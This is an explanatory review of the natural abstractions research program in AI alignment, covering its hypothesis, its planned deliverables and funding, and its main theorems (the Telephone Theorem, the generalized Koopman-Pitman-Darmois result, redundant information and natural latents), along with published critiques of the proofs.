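# The natural abstractions research program: what it aimed for and what it has delivered

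## What the program set out to show and to build

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that a wide range of other minds would also arrive at most everyday human concepts, such as *tree* or *temperature*, because the structure of the world favours them. An abstraction is a summary of part of the world that drops most of the detail, and it is natural if many different minds would come to use it. Those minds could belong to animals or aliens, but AI systems are the case that motivates the research.

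John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want), has worked on abstraction since about 2020, and David Lorell later joined him. They hope to prove and test the hypothesis, and to turn the resulting theory into tools for finding and reading the concepts inside an AI system. In 2021 Wentworth described in some detail what the work should produce, so outsiders can check the results against his description.

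### A gas and a tree

Wentworth (2025) describes the standard physical example, a gas in a sealed box, in the year-end update of *The Plan*, his running statement of strategy. Every collision between molecules multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities. If each collision made an error ten times larger, an observer who began with an error of one part in a trillion would know nothing useful about a molecule's velocity after a dozen collisions. No real observer measures the starting state perfectly, so almost all information about individual molecules soon becomes useless for prediction. But the box keeps its volume, and however often the molecules collide, the gas keeps the same total energy and the same amount of matter. Before long, these quantities are all that an observer can usefully know when forecasting what the gas will do.

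For a fixed amount of gas in a fixed box, knowing the energy is equivalent to knowing the temperature. Someone who wants to predict how hard the gas will push on a distant piston needs the temperature, not the positions of the molecules. The same would be true of an alien physicist or a superintelligent AI. Wentworth treats this as the model case because the argument depends on the gas and hardly at all on the mind studying it.

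Wentworth sees the same pattern well beyond gases. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021), the post that launched the project, gives the example of a gear in a gearbox. The gear contains an enormous number of moving atoms, but a single number, its angle of rotation, is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. Similarly, billions of things might affect the speed of a sled on a slope, including the phase of the moon, but an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them gets a consistent speed. Wentworth argues that science could not work as it does unless low-dimensional summaries, meaning summaries with few numbers in them, were usually available.

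A tree is an everyday example. It contains vast numbers of cells, each with its own chemistry, but a person on the far side of a field can use its position, size and species to predict a good deal about it, including where its shade will fall and that it will still be there tomorrow. If the hypothesis is right, an AI system that learns about the same world will form much the same summary. The example conflates a particular tree with the category of trees, and one reader who commented on the 2025 update objected that the program's theory does so too.

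Wentworth has a separate argument for categories, based on how quickly children learn words, which he gave in 2022 in episode 15 of AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research. A baby who hears "apple" once or twice while looking at one can pick out other apples. If an image is a string of a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible images and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them into apples and non-apples. Each labelled example rules out at most half of the remaining ways, so a learner with no prior preference among them would need about 2^1,000,000 examples. Babies must therefore start with a strong sense of which groupings are candidates for a word, and Wentworth thinks natural abstractions are the obvious explanation.

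The arithmetic shows that babies bring something to the task, but it is weaker evidence about where that something comes from. Human babies and the adults who teach them have very similar brains, so shared inheritance could explain much of what Wentworth attributes to the structure of the world. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to study minds that are built differently, and trained neural networks are the main ones available.

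### Latent variables, independence and entropy

The program's mathematics uses several ideas from statistics, including the latent variable, a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly but that explains patterns in what people do observe. A coin's bias is a simple example. Suppose a drawer holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90 percent of the time and one that lands heads 10 percent, and someone draws a coin without knowing which kind it is. The chance of heads on the first flip is 50 percent. If the first flip comes up heads, the chance of heads on the second rises to 82 percent, because the first result is evidence about the kind of coin.

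Two quantities are independent if learning one does not change the odds for the other, so these two flips are not independent. But suppose the person learns that the coin is of the 90 percent kind. The chance of heads on the second flip is now 90 percent whatever happened on the first. The flips are independent *given* the bias. Writing X₁ and X₂ for the flips and Λ for the bias, the condition is

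P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

A latent variable with this property mediates between the observations: everything that one flip can reveal about the other passes through the bias.

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about a variable. The formula is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where the sum runs over the possible values of X. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, a roll of a fair die about 2.58, and a flip of the 90 percent coin about 0.47. Conditional entropy, H(Y | X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. In the drawer example, the kind of coin starts with one bit of entropy, has 0.47 bits left after one flip, and has almost none after twenty. H(Y | X) is zero when X determines Y. In most real examples it is small but not zero, so X almost determines Y.

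With these terms, the 2021 idea of an abstraction can be defined fairly exactly as a low-dimensional summary that, once known, leaves the internal details of far-apart parts of the world independent of each other. In an electronic circuit, for instance, the jostling of molecules in one resistor is independent of the jostling in a distant one, given each component's simple law of behaviour (for a resistor, voltage equals current times resistance). Noise between the resistors wipes out any other information one carries about the other. The program's later work on natural latents adds a second condition.

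Different minds might not share latent variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) connects this problem to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's point that two theories can make identical predictions while differing completely in their internal structure. On AXRP, Wentworth gave the more mechanical example of a system that could encrypt all its inputs, work on what looks like noise, decrypt at the end, and perform perfectly well. Good performance alone therefore doesn't guarantee that two minds share concepts. Wentworth expects the way evolution and machine learning search for solutions to make sharing more likely. Both tend to find solutions that still work after small changes to the system's parameters or surroundings, and he thinks such solutions favour natural abstractions. He had no proof of this in 2022.

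### The three claims of 2021

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides the hypothesis into three claims, and Wentworth paired each of them with a type of experiment.

- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself can carry all the information that matters far away. This is an empirical claim. To test it, Wentworth proposed to run a detailed simulation of something realistic and measure how many dimensions the information at a distance really has.
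- *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language. This is empirical too. The same simulation would serve, and the question would be whether the summaries are ones that a person recognises.
- *Convergence*: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries. Wentworth called this the more mathematical claim, one that theorems should ideally settle, though he expected to need experiments to find out which theorems to prove. The matching experiment is to train a system in a simulated environment whose abstractions are already known and look for them inside it.

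The claims can fail separately. The world might allow many different compact summaries, so two minds could each have a good set and still not understand each other. Or AI systems might converge on a common set that only partly overlaps with the human one. The hypothesis does allow some minds to lack some concepts. People on an equatorial island may have no notion of snow, for example. It requires only that minds that do develop a concept of snow develop roughly the same one.

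Wentworth left open how wide the "wide variety" has to be. When Filan asked him on AXRP in 2022 which agents he had in mind, he replied that the mathematics did not yet address the question. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) offers a more modest alternative, comparing shared concepts to the similar shapes of sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins, which had very different ancestors but faced similar pressures. On this view, different systems often share concepts, but a change of architecture or training could break the agreement. Experiments that find similar concepts in similar AI systems fit both views equally well. Only results from quite dissimilar systems, or a theorem, would favour Wentworth's.

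### Why alignment researchers would want it to be true

People care about trees, cars and other people, not the quantum fields that make them up at the lowest level. In other words, human values are functions of human latent variables. To make an AI system act on those values, researchers have to express them in terms that connect with the system's own variables, and there may be no good way to do this if those variables are alien. If the hypothesis holds, the AI already has internal counterparts of most of the things people care about, and researchers only have to find them. They could look inside a network and identify its concepts. Wentworth's proposal, Retarget the Search, is to then aim the system's planning at a suitable one. He also said on AXRP that methods for learning human values from data would only need to search among values that concern large-scale objects, an immensely smaller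 set than all possible preferences over physical states.

He also argues that abstraction is a bottleneck shared by many different alignment plans, and this broader claim has done more to steer the research. In the original 2021 version of *The Plan*, he listed questions that he thought all depended on understanding abstraction. How can one separate a subsystem from a larger system reliably enough to declare that a trained network contains no hidden agent? Will an AI have internal notions of *tree* or *rock* that match the human ones? How can one translate a network's concepts into human terms without missing anything important? Even the notion of an agent depends on a boundary between the agent and its environment, and since fundamental physics contains no such boundary, it has to come from somebody's abstraction.

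In practice, this means working on the shared obstacle rather than on any single plan. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth treats plans as possible trajectories and aims at whatever blocks most of them. His own preferred trajectory changed. In 2021 he aimed for "ambitious value learning", an AI that correctly learns human values and then optimises for them; by 2023 he favoured interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained networks) followed by Retarget the Search. The work on abstraction continued through the change, as it should if it addresses an obstacle common to both plans. One drawback of this flexibility is that the failure of any one plan provides very little evidence about whether the research was worth doing.

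Filan raised a fair objection to the bottleneck argument in the interview. *Agent* is a word, he said, but nobody needs a philosophy of language to study agents. Wentworth partly agreed, allowing that agency might be like force, mass and pressure, which physicists defined without any general theory of abstraction. But he replied that researchers were not finding the right definition quickly, and that he expected working through abstraction to be much faster. His argument is therefore more a prediction about speed than a demonstration that other approaches would fail. It also depends on his low opinion of the alternatives. In the 2025 update he describes natural abstraction as the obstacle for plans that are "not-otherwise-doomed", and dismisses half a dozen common proposals that do not face it. A researcher who thinks better of those proposals has less reason to accept that abstraction is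 the bottleneck.

### Theory before iteration

Wentworth argued in *The Plan* that the usual engineering cycle of building, testing and rebuilding would not yet work for alignment, because nobody understood the goal well enough to recognise a step towards it. Researchers can invent stand-in measures of alignment and improve AI systems on them, but he did not expect those gains to bring an aligned and very capable AI much closer. He compared the effort to trying to reach the moon by improving the range of gliders. He added that builders got from castles to skyscrapers by drawing on advances in materials and structural science, not by iterating on stone towers.

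The analogies illustrate Wentworth's view but give it little support, because the dispute is about whether present AI systems resemble gliders. His example of modularity is a better argument. Trained networks and living things both tend to consist of fairly separate parts. A researcher could train many networks, score each for modularity and fit a curve. The curve would probably predict well until someone built a network unlike any in the sample. An explanation of *why* modularity appears, and under what conditions, could be adapted to the new network. Wentworth highly values knowledge that carries over to new cases because the AI systems that worry him most do not exist yet.

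He wanted engineering goals to keep the theory tied to evidence, noting that failed attempts to build amplifiers had led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors. He also expected most of the effort to go into making a correct theory work on real systems, a problem he calls the theory-practice gap. He thought this would be hard only the first few times, just as other field-effect transistors followed with far less trouble once one worked.

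Wentworth's background in systems biology and financial markets, which he described to AXRP, helps to explain the approach. Biologists describe *E. coli* as gathering information and pursuing goals, but their models of it are plain dynamical systems in which nobody can point to a goal. He learned from markets to distrust existing theory. Certain theorems seem to imply that any trader whom nobody can exploit must behave as if it maximised a single measure of value. An ideal market is unexploitable but does not behave that way, because its behaviour depends on how wealth shifts among its participants, an effect the theorems assume away. If the participants go from holding 100 shares each of two companies to holding 150 of each, the rate at which they will then swap one for the other depends on who grew rich along the way.

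Wentworth wanted a general theory of agents that he could correct using cases like these. In *The Plan* he contrasted this with past work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that had long studied the foundations of agency. He still rated it the best organisation of its kind. Its researchers had treated agents that copy themselves as a problem about proof systems that verify their successors. Wentworth would have treated them as a first model of evolution, which he could then test against biological data.

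Wentworth wrote in 2021 that if he came to believe human-level AI was 18 to 24 months away, he would stop working on foundations and assemble the best available solution from whatever he understood by then. In the 2025 update, he and Lorell are less ready to switch. They expect to hand some of the work to AI systems if time is short, but they mostly intend to stay with foundations until very late, because people will need that understanding to tell real progress from plausible rubbish.

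### People and money

The program is small. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that one to ten full-time equivalents work on the agenda. It names Wentworth, Lorell, Paul Colognese and Sam Eisenstat, but also counts related work by others among the outputs, so the core program is smaller than the upper figure suggests.

The program's first dedicated grant was $35,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's long-term prospects. Wentworth planned to spend at least six months on the project. According to the fund's *May 2021* grant report, four of its six managers gave the application the highest possible score, one gave a lower score and one did not score it. Evan Hubinger, who wrote up the decision, found the work "very exciting" and thought it would help people understand how AI models work internally.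 He had been impressed by an earlier post in which Wentworth argued that AI systems might learn human concepts closely enough to be aligned more or less by default. Hubinger did not expect the project to change his mind much on that question, but he would have backed Wentworth on his record alone.

The sums were larger by 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $258,000 for research led by Wentworth and $230,000 for research led by Lorell, with Jaan Tallinn as the funder and Lightcone Infrastructure as the receiving charity. The two amounts together are about 1.4 percent of the $34.33 million recommended in the round. Wentworth and Lorell thank both funds in their 2025 paper.

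### The deliverables

Between them, the two documents of 2021 name five things that the program was to produce.

1. Algorithms that extract abstractions from a simulation. The brute-force method requires averaging over every possible value of a huge number of noise variables, which no computer can do for a realistic system, so *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* puts practical algorithms first. They did not have to be fully general or very precise at the start. By the time of *The Plan*, Wentworth hoped to have efficient versions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022.
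2. A way to check whether a trained system has learned a given abstraction. Without one, nobody could run the convergence experiments.
3. A "thermometer" for abstractions, which Wentworth called the holy grail of the project. Placed in any of a fairly broad class of environments, it would provably find all the abstractions that can be learned there and present them in a standard, readable form. Researchers could point it at a trained network to find out whether the network has a concept of a tree or of human values, and get a quantity as the answer. Pointed at the real world, it would provide the final test of the hypothesis.
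4. Strong interpretability tools. Wentworth expected these sooner than the full theory, and he hoped that other engineers would take his algorithms and apply them to neural networks while he moved on.
5. Theorems about which systems learn which abstractions in which environments, and after those a larger family that he calls selection theorems. These are results about what a system must contain if some process of selection, such as evolution or the training of a network, has shaped it. Modularity was to be the first major target.

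These goals were not equally well defined. It is clear whether an algorithm runs on a realistic simulation, and outsiders can compare an interpretability tool with its rivals. The theorems were much less settled. Wentworth wrote in the project introduction that he was not sure what they should state, and in 2022 he told AXRP that the field lacked a proper definition of modularity to use in stating them. The thermometer would pass its final test if it produced concepts that people recognise, but he did not specify how many it would have to produce or who would judge. A reader who later reviewed the project introduction asked what would count as success or failure in the testing, and found no answer in the post.

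## The first theorems, 2020 to 2022

Wentworth began in 2020 by defining an abstraction of a system as the information about it that is relevant far away. His *Public Static* gives the example of typing 3+4 into a calculator. The exact voltages in the circuit affect things more than a few microns away only through the 7 on the display, so the user can ignore the voltages and just read the 7. "Far away" can also mean distant in time or separated by many intermediate steps.

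To write this down, let X be the detailed state of a system and Y any variable far from it. A summary f(X) keeps everything relevant at a distance if

P(Y | f(X)) = P(Y | X) for every such Y.

Someone who knows the summary can then predict distant things as well as someone who knows every detail. The complete state passes this test trivially, so the useful summaries are the smallest ones that pass. Wentworth expected them to be very small. In a numerical example from the slides for his talk *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, the largest singular value of a covariance matrix is about 598,000 and the next is 121, so a single combination of variables accounts for nearly all the covariance.

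Such a summary is too slow to compute by brute force, and it can also be too large to write down. If a chair consists of 100 patches of wood and each patch can be in ten states, a table of probabilities for all the combinations would need 10^100 entries. Wentworth therefore looked for theorems about the form such summaries must take, hoping that an algorithm could then find and store them.

### The Telephone Theorem

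Wentworth proved in 2021 that long chains of variables in general behave like the game of Telephone, in which each player in a line whispers a message to the next. By the end of a long line, the words are usually lost unless nearly everyone passed them on nearly perfectly, though something like the message's length may survive. In *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023), he describes the theorem as his main foundation for the math of abstraction over the previous year and a half.

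The theorem applies to a Markov chain M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …, in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The variables might be successive shells of air around a hot toaster, or snapshots of a gas at successive moments. Each variable has to include everything through which the variables before and after it can interact. For example, if players in a game of Telephone can ask for a repeat, the variable must also include the speaker's memory.

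The mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ) = H(M₀) − H(M₀ | Mₙ) is the number of bits by which knowing Mₙ reduces uncertainty about M₀.

1. Passing a message along cannot add information about the start, so the mutual information never rises.
2. It cannot fall below zero, so it must approach some limit.
3. Near that limit each step loses almost nothing, so whatever information remains is passing from layer to layer almost perfectly.

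Leon Lang's *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* gives the exact condition for perfect transmission when the variables have finitely many values. A step from Mₙ to Mₙ₊₁ loses no information about M₀ if and only if there are functions fₙ and fₙ₊₁ such that fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1, and each function captures everything that its layer reveals about M₀. Wentworth calls such an equality a deterministic constraint. For example, the energy of an isolated box of gas is the same from one moment to the next. In the general proof, Lang takes fₙ(Mₙ) to be P(M₀ | Mₙ), the probabilities that an observer of layer n would assign to the possible starting states. If no information is lost between two layers, observers of the two layers must always arrive at the same probabilities.

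To illustrate the theorem, suppose the state consists of two bits, each initially set by a fair coin flip. The first bit never changes. At each step, the second bit either keeps its value or takes a fresh random one, with equal probability. After n steps, the second bit matches its starting value with probability (1 + 2⁻ⁿ)/2.

| Steps | Chance that the second bit matches its start | Information about the starting state |
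|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2 bits |
| 1 | 75% | 1.19 bits |
| 2 | 62.5% | 1.05 bits |
| 3 | 56.25% | 1.01 bits |

After ten steps, less than a millionth of a bit remains from the second coin flip. The total approaches 1 bit, all of it in the bit that never changes.

The constraints only need to hold in the limit. In this example, an observer of layer 1 has 75 percent confidence about the second bit's starting value and an observer of layer 2 has 62.5 percent. The probabilities for successive layers get closer further down the chain but never match exactly. In a subtler example from Wentworth, someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, with a random error of standard deviation σ in each, then throws the original away and cuts two copies of each copy, and so on. No string has exactly its parent's length, but the average length in one generation gets closer and closer to the average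 in the next because the errors increasingly cancel out. In the limit, the whole collection is as informative about the original as one measurement with an error of standard deviation σ.

Wentworth thought this was useful in practice because finding constraints means solving equations, which is much easier than averaging over a vast number of unknown variables.

### Summaries of a fixed size

Even if an algorithm finds the conserved quantities, it still has to store the probabilities of all the low-level details given those quantities. To address this problem, Wentworth turned to an old result about sufficient statistics. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that carries as much information about the unknown parameter as all the data together. For example, someone estimating a coin's bias can discard the order of the flips and keep only the number of heads and the number of flips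 (Cook 2020, *Sufficient statistic paradox*). For a normal distribution, the sample mean and variance are enough, regardless of the number of observations.

Few distributions allow this. Koopman (1936), in *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic*, and independently Pitman and Darmois, found that if observations are independent and come from the same distribution, a summary of fixed size exists for ever more data only if that distribution belongs to an exponential family. The probability of the data X₁, …, Xₙ given the parameter Θ must then have the form

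P(X | Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp( f(Θ) · Σᵢ g(Xᵢ) ) · Πᵢ h(Xᵢ),

where f and g produce short lists of numbers, h is a positive function, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The sum of the g(Xᵢ) is the summary. For coin flips, g is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so the sum counts the heads. For a normal distribution g(x) is the pair (x, x²). The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, is outside the family: even when its centre is the only unknown, no fixed-size summary will do.

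Readers of *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* pointed out that the theorem needs two conditions Wentworth had omitted. First, the range of possible values must not depend on the parameter. If observations are spread evenly between 0 and an unknown θ, the largest observation is a sufficient summary, although this is not an exponential family. Second, the summary must be a reasonably smooth function of the data, since otherwise any number of measurements could be packed into a single number by interleaving their digits. Both conditions are standard, and neither weakens Wentworth's use of the theorem much.

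Cook reports that the statistician Persi Diaconis found the result paradoxical, because modern statistics works with far richer classes of distributions than the exponential families. *KPD is a weak obstruction* argues that the theorem is less of a barrier than it looks, and constructs models with sufficient statistics for data that are not independent and identically distributed. Wentworth took the restriction as good news. If summaries exist only for a narrow class of distributions, and the world is full of summaries, then an algorithm might need to handle only that class. It could store a short list of features and weights instead of the 10^100 entries for the chair.

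But the parts of a chair are neither independent nor identical, so he first had to extend the theorem. His version in *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* requires only that the variables form a sparse network, where each variable interacts directly with few others. Some variables may then be exceptions to the exponential form. With a summary of D numbers, at most D variables can be exceptions if the variables are independent given the parameter. In a network where no variable has more than k others in its immediate neighbourhood, the number of exceptions is less than k²D. A circuit of simple logic gates has k = 6, so in a network that sparse, a ten-number summary of a million variables would allow fewer than 360 exceptions.

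The extended theorem is still about estimating a parameter from data. Wentworth needed a result about predicting one part of a system from a distant part, and he did not yet have a proof connecting the two problems.

### Redundant information

A drawback of the Telephone Theorem is that the summary depends on which sequence of layers one draws around an object. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), Wentworth removed that choice by starting from a different intuition, that a good abstraction is information that many parts of the world carry redundantly. For example, one can work out how fast a spinning gear turns from any small patch of it, and then predict the motion of every other patch. Similarly, a person can learn from almost any pencil that pencils contain graphite, and apply the fact to all the others.

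Wentworth made this precise with a procedure that starts from a set of variables with known values. One variable's value is discarded and replaced with a random draw from its distribution given all the others. The same step is then applied to another variable, and so on. The redundant information is the mutual information between the original values and the values after a very long run. The procedure is essentially Gibbs sampling, a standard method for drawing samples from complicated distributions. Statisticians usually want information about the starting values to be lost quickly, whereas Wentworth was interested in the information that remains however long the procedure runs.

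Suppose one variable is a coin flip and the other is a perfect written record of the result. Either one can be discarded and restored from the other, so the bit is never lost. If the record is wrong 10 percent of the time, each round of discarding and restoring both in turn has roughly a 20 percent chance of losing the original value, and after 100 rounds almost no information about it is left.

Most real cases are in between. Suppose N people each measure a stick with a random error of standard deviation σ, and we then alternately resample the stick's length and all the measurements. Wentworth calculated that the length drifts by about σ√(2T/N) over T rounds. With a million measurements and 100 rounds, the drift is about 1 percent of σ, so the length is nearly conserved. With 100 measurements and 10,000 rounds, the drift is about 14σ, so the information about the original length is lost.

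His main claim was that variables far apart in a network are independent given everything that survives resampling, whichever sequence of layers one chooses. A single summary would then serve for the whole system. He offered proof sketches at what he called physics-level rigour and expected them to contain subtle errors. A more basic difficulty is that in a finite system where every combination of values is possible, resampling eventually erases all information about the starting values, so by this definition there is no redundant information. Wentworth therefore assumed infinitely many variables. The result then depends on whether the number of variables or the number of rounds goes to infinity first, as the stick example shows. He wrote that he would mostly set the problem aside and hope a mathematician would sort it out.

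In December 2022 he proposed another formulation, the minimal latent, which is the variable with the least information that still makes all the observed variables independent of one another. He argued that it contains only redundant information. Knowing every observed variable except one also makes them independent, because only one is still unknown. The minimal latent therefore can't hold any information about the system that those known variables lack. Since this is true whichever variable is left out, the minimal latent must survive the loss of any single variable, and therefore resampling.

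### Proofs and claims

In March 2023, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan examined this work in *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*. They first separated two claims that people tended to conflate, though either could be true without the other. The *universality hypothesis* is that many minds learn similar abstractions. The *redundant information hypothesis* is that redundancy is the right mathematical description of those abstractions. They divided the two hypotheses into eight narrower claims and added a background claim that the universe allows good abstractions at all.

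They also did much of the mathematical cleanup that Wentworth had hoped for. Chan wrote a formal proof of the Telephone Theorem, and Lang wrote one for the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, apart from some technical conditions. Both results had been public for about a year and a half without a full proof. The claims about redundant information and minimal latents remained sketches.

The two main theorems held up, but the reviewers found that they established less than Wentworth had said. In his 2022 post on redundancy, he called the abstractability claim of 2021 "now basically proven". That claim was that a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system carries the information relevant far away. He noted in the same passage that the mathematics had not yet addressed the summary's dimension, but Jenner, Lang and Chan considered the small dimension to be the claim itself. The Telephone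 Theorem does not guarantee a small summary, because a chain that copies every bit perfectly satisfies the theorem and its summary is as large as the original system.

This criticism seems clearly right, and Wentworth accepted it, replying that he had been "a bit overexcited" at the time. For a while he had assumed, from experience with physics, that there would be few deterministic constraints in practice, but he now thought this was "arguably not true in general at all".

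No theorem supported two other claims. The first was that different minds would learn the same abstractions, since the results described only the environment and not the learner. The second was that abstractions come in separate units. A gear's speed and temperature are both redundant, but so is the speed squared times the temperature, or any other combination of the two. The theory defined all the redundant information at once and gave no reason for a mind to divide it into speed and temperature.

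Meanwhile, the argument for the connection to exponential families had failed. Wentworth had hoped to apply the generalised theorem using the information that survives resampling as the summary. This required the network to stay sparse after conditioning on the summary, and he told the reviewers that his proof that it would was wrong. He gave an 80 percent chance that the whole statement about exponential families was false. His proof sketch that distant variables are independent given the redundant information used the same step, so it also needs repair.

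Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who published his own review soon afterwards, had a more basic objection to this line of work. He sympathised with the aim and had pursued something like it himself. But the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem assumes that a small summary of the data exists, and Soares thought that most of what needed explaining was why such a summary exists, for example why a brief look at a few windows tells people so much about windows in general.

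In their discussions, Wentworth had argued that the theorem would apply as long as the information shared between distant parts was small. Soares answered that a small unknown does not guarantee a small summary of the evidence about it. For example, data from a Cauchy distribution with a single unknown number have no fixed-size summary. Wentworth agreed that he had been confusing the two, and called it "a great big gap in the current theorems".

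### Encodings and coordinates

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another in principle, regardless of how much work it takes to extract that information. Jenner, Lang and Chan give the example of a one-way permutation, a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If it is used to scramble a message, the result contains all the information in the original, but practically no one can read it. Two minds could therefore share every abstraction in the information-theoretic sense and still be unable to understand each other. This matters for the program because researchers want to find an AI system's concepts in order to read them. Wentworth said he "totally" agreed, and that the representation of abstractions had been his main work for the previous month.

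The reviewers objected that redundancy depends on the choice of variables, but he resisted this. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Either particle's position then shows which side both are on, so that information is redundant. But a physicist could equally describe the same pair by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles. If the centre of mass is discarded, the separation doesn't show which side they were on, so the information is no longer redundant even though the particles haven't changed.

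Wentworth answered that physics supplies the right variables. Interactions are local, he argued, so the world can sensibly be divided into small patches of space and time, and no reasonable description would mix the states of five distant patches. How each patch is described internally should not affect the result. The reviewers remained sceptical. They noted that a centre of mass can combine the positions of a huge number of particles, yet physicists consider it a reasonable variable, and that a long series of overlapping local changes can add up to a change involving very many variables.

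Wentworth's reply may well be adequate for gears and gases. It is harder to apply to pencils, because the variables there are whole objects that someone must pick out before the resampling can begin.

### Infinite systems and finite windows

The most serious problem was that the theorems described infinite limits. Jenner, Lang and Chan pointed out that a gear's speed is relevant a few feet away but not in another galaxy, where noise has wiped out all information about it. Taken literally, the limit of infinite distance excludes nearly every abstraction people use.

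The difficulty is clear if we change the two-bit example so that the second bit takes a fresh random value with probability 1/500 at each step, instead of 1/2. After 100 steps the state still carries about 1.56 bits about the start, and the total falls to about 1.01 bits only after 1,000 steps. The second bit is therefore useful to anyone working within 100 steps, but the Telephone Theorem gives the same limit of 1 bit for both chains.

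The same argument does give some results for finite chains. If a chain starts with H bits of entropy, at least one of its n steps must lose no more than H/n bits. That guarantees a stretch where information is nearly conserved, but it doesn't determine how large the conserved part is or whether two observers would describe it the same way.

Soares ran into the same limitation while trying to understand a version of the resampling theorem. He built a counterexample, and Wentworth replied that the variables in the sequence must never repeat, so the theorem needed infinitely many. Soares then found an infinite system in which the mutual information in the limit differed from the limit of the mutual information in ever larger finite systems. Wentworth agreed that this could happen. Soares considered this a fatal flaw because the world contains only finitely many windows, and a theorem about infinitely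 many need not be even approximately true of them.

He also objected to the comparison with physics. Physicists often use equations that work well for finite systems and ignore mathematicians' worries about infinity, but Wentworth's theorem held at infinity and gave no guidance about finite cases. Soares thought a repaired version was plausible and said he would like to see one, but he complained that Wentworth had presented suggestive mathematics as though it supported his conclusions. Oliver Habryka, who had asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two, did not feel misled. He said Wentworth had told him that nothing in the mathematics was very robust yet.

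Wentworth replied to Soares that they had talked more than a year before the review appeared, when his own estimate of how widely the results applied was at a high point. He told Jenner, Lang and Chan that he wrote informally because polishing proofs in the wrong framework wastes effort, and that he had written sketches at the level of precision he expected to carry over to the right one. Jenner answered that most of the work would be turning these ideas into real statements about finite systems, but that Wentworth's posts gave the impression that much of the theory was already done.

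They agreed that the theorems lacked error bounds. In *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, Wentworth had expected the proofs to extend to approximations, so that a system with a nearly sufficient summary would nearly have the exponential form. By 2023 he acknowledged that he had "definitely underestimated" how hard this would be and had not known the best way to handle finite approximations when he wrote the early posts. Without error bounds, the theorems could not be applied to a real gearbox or a trained network, where the constraints hold only roughly and the number of parts is finite.

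## Natural latents, the main mathematical result

Wentworth and Lorell supplied the missing error bounds in 2023, when they introduced natural latents. A natural latent captures the information that parts of a finite system share. The theorems about natural latents still hold, to within a stated number of bits, when their conditions are only roughly true. In the 2025 update of *The Plan*, they write that one could reasonably call natural latents the only rigorous foothold on the core problem so far. Their September 2025 paper states the result best, treating it as a problem of translation between two agents.

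### Alice and Bob

Suppose Alice and Bob have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment, and both models give the same distribution P(X₁, X₂) over two observations, X₁ and X₂. The observations might be the states of two distant chunks of gas, or two batches of coin flips. Alice explains them with a latent variable Λᴬ and Bob with Λᴮ, and these latents may have nothing obvious in common.

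Wentworth and Lorell require each agent's latent to mediate between the observations only within that agent's own model. Bob's latent qualifies if X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λᴮ in Bob's model, and the condition does not require checking this independence against real frequencies.

Alice wants a guarantee that her latent Λᴬ is a function of Bob's latent Λᴮ, so that anyone who knew Λᴮ could work out Λᴬ. She doesn't know which latent Bob uses, so the guarantee has to cover every latent he might use. Alice could be a person and Bob an AI system. Or Alice could be a physicist who uses Newton's theory of gravity and wants to know which of its concepts will survive in any later theory that makes the same predictions.

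### Mediation and redundancy in bits

Mediation is rarely exact in practice. The error is the number of bits that one observation still reveals about the other to someone who already knows the latent:

I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε_med.

Redundancy is the second condition. A variable Λ′ is redundant over the observations if each of them alone is enough to work out its value, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The paper's example is a photograph of a bicycle, where any small patch of the frame shows the bicycle's colour. The error is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing just one observation:

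H(Λ′ | X₁) ≤ ε_red and H(Λ′ | X₂) ≤ ε_red.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. For two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium, temperature is a natural latent, because either chunk is enough to measure it and the remaining details of the two chunks are independent given the temperature. Satisfying only one condition is easy. The complete state of one chunk mediates perfectly but includes details that can't be determined from the other chunk. A constant, such as the number 7, is perfectly redundant but doesn't explain any of the correlation between the chunks.

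### A mediator determines every redundant variable

The main theorem connects the two conditions. If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. In the approximate case,

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

One can picture Λ as the only pipe between the two observations. Both ends have the information in Λ′, so it must have passed through the pipe. The exact proof is almost as short:

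1. Given Λ, the observations are independent.
2. One can compute Λ′ from X₁ alone, and compute it again from X₂ alone. Given Λ, these two results must also be independent, because they are functions of independent variables.
3. The two results are always equal. A variable can be independent of an exact copy of itself only if it has a single possible value, so Λ must fix the value of Λ′.

For example, pressure and temperature together mediate between distant chunks of a gas. Either chunk is enough to tell whether the gas is hotter than 50°C, and the pressure and temperature also determine this.

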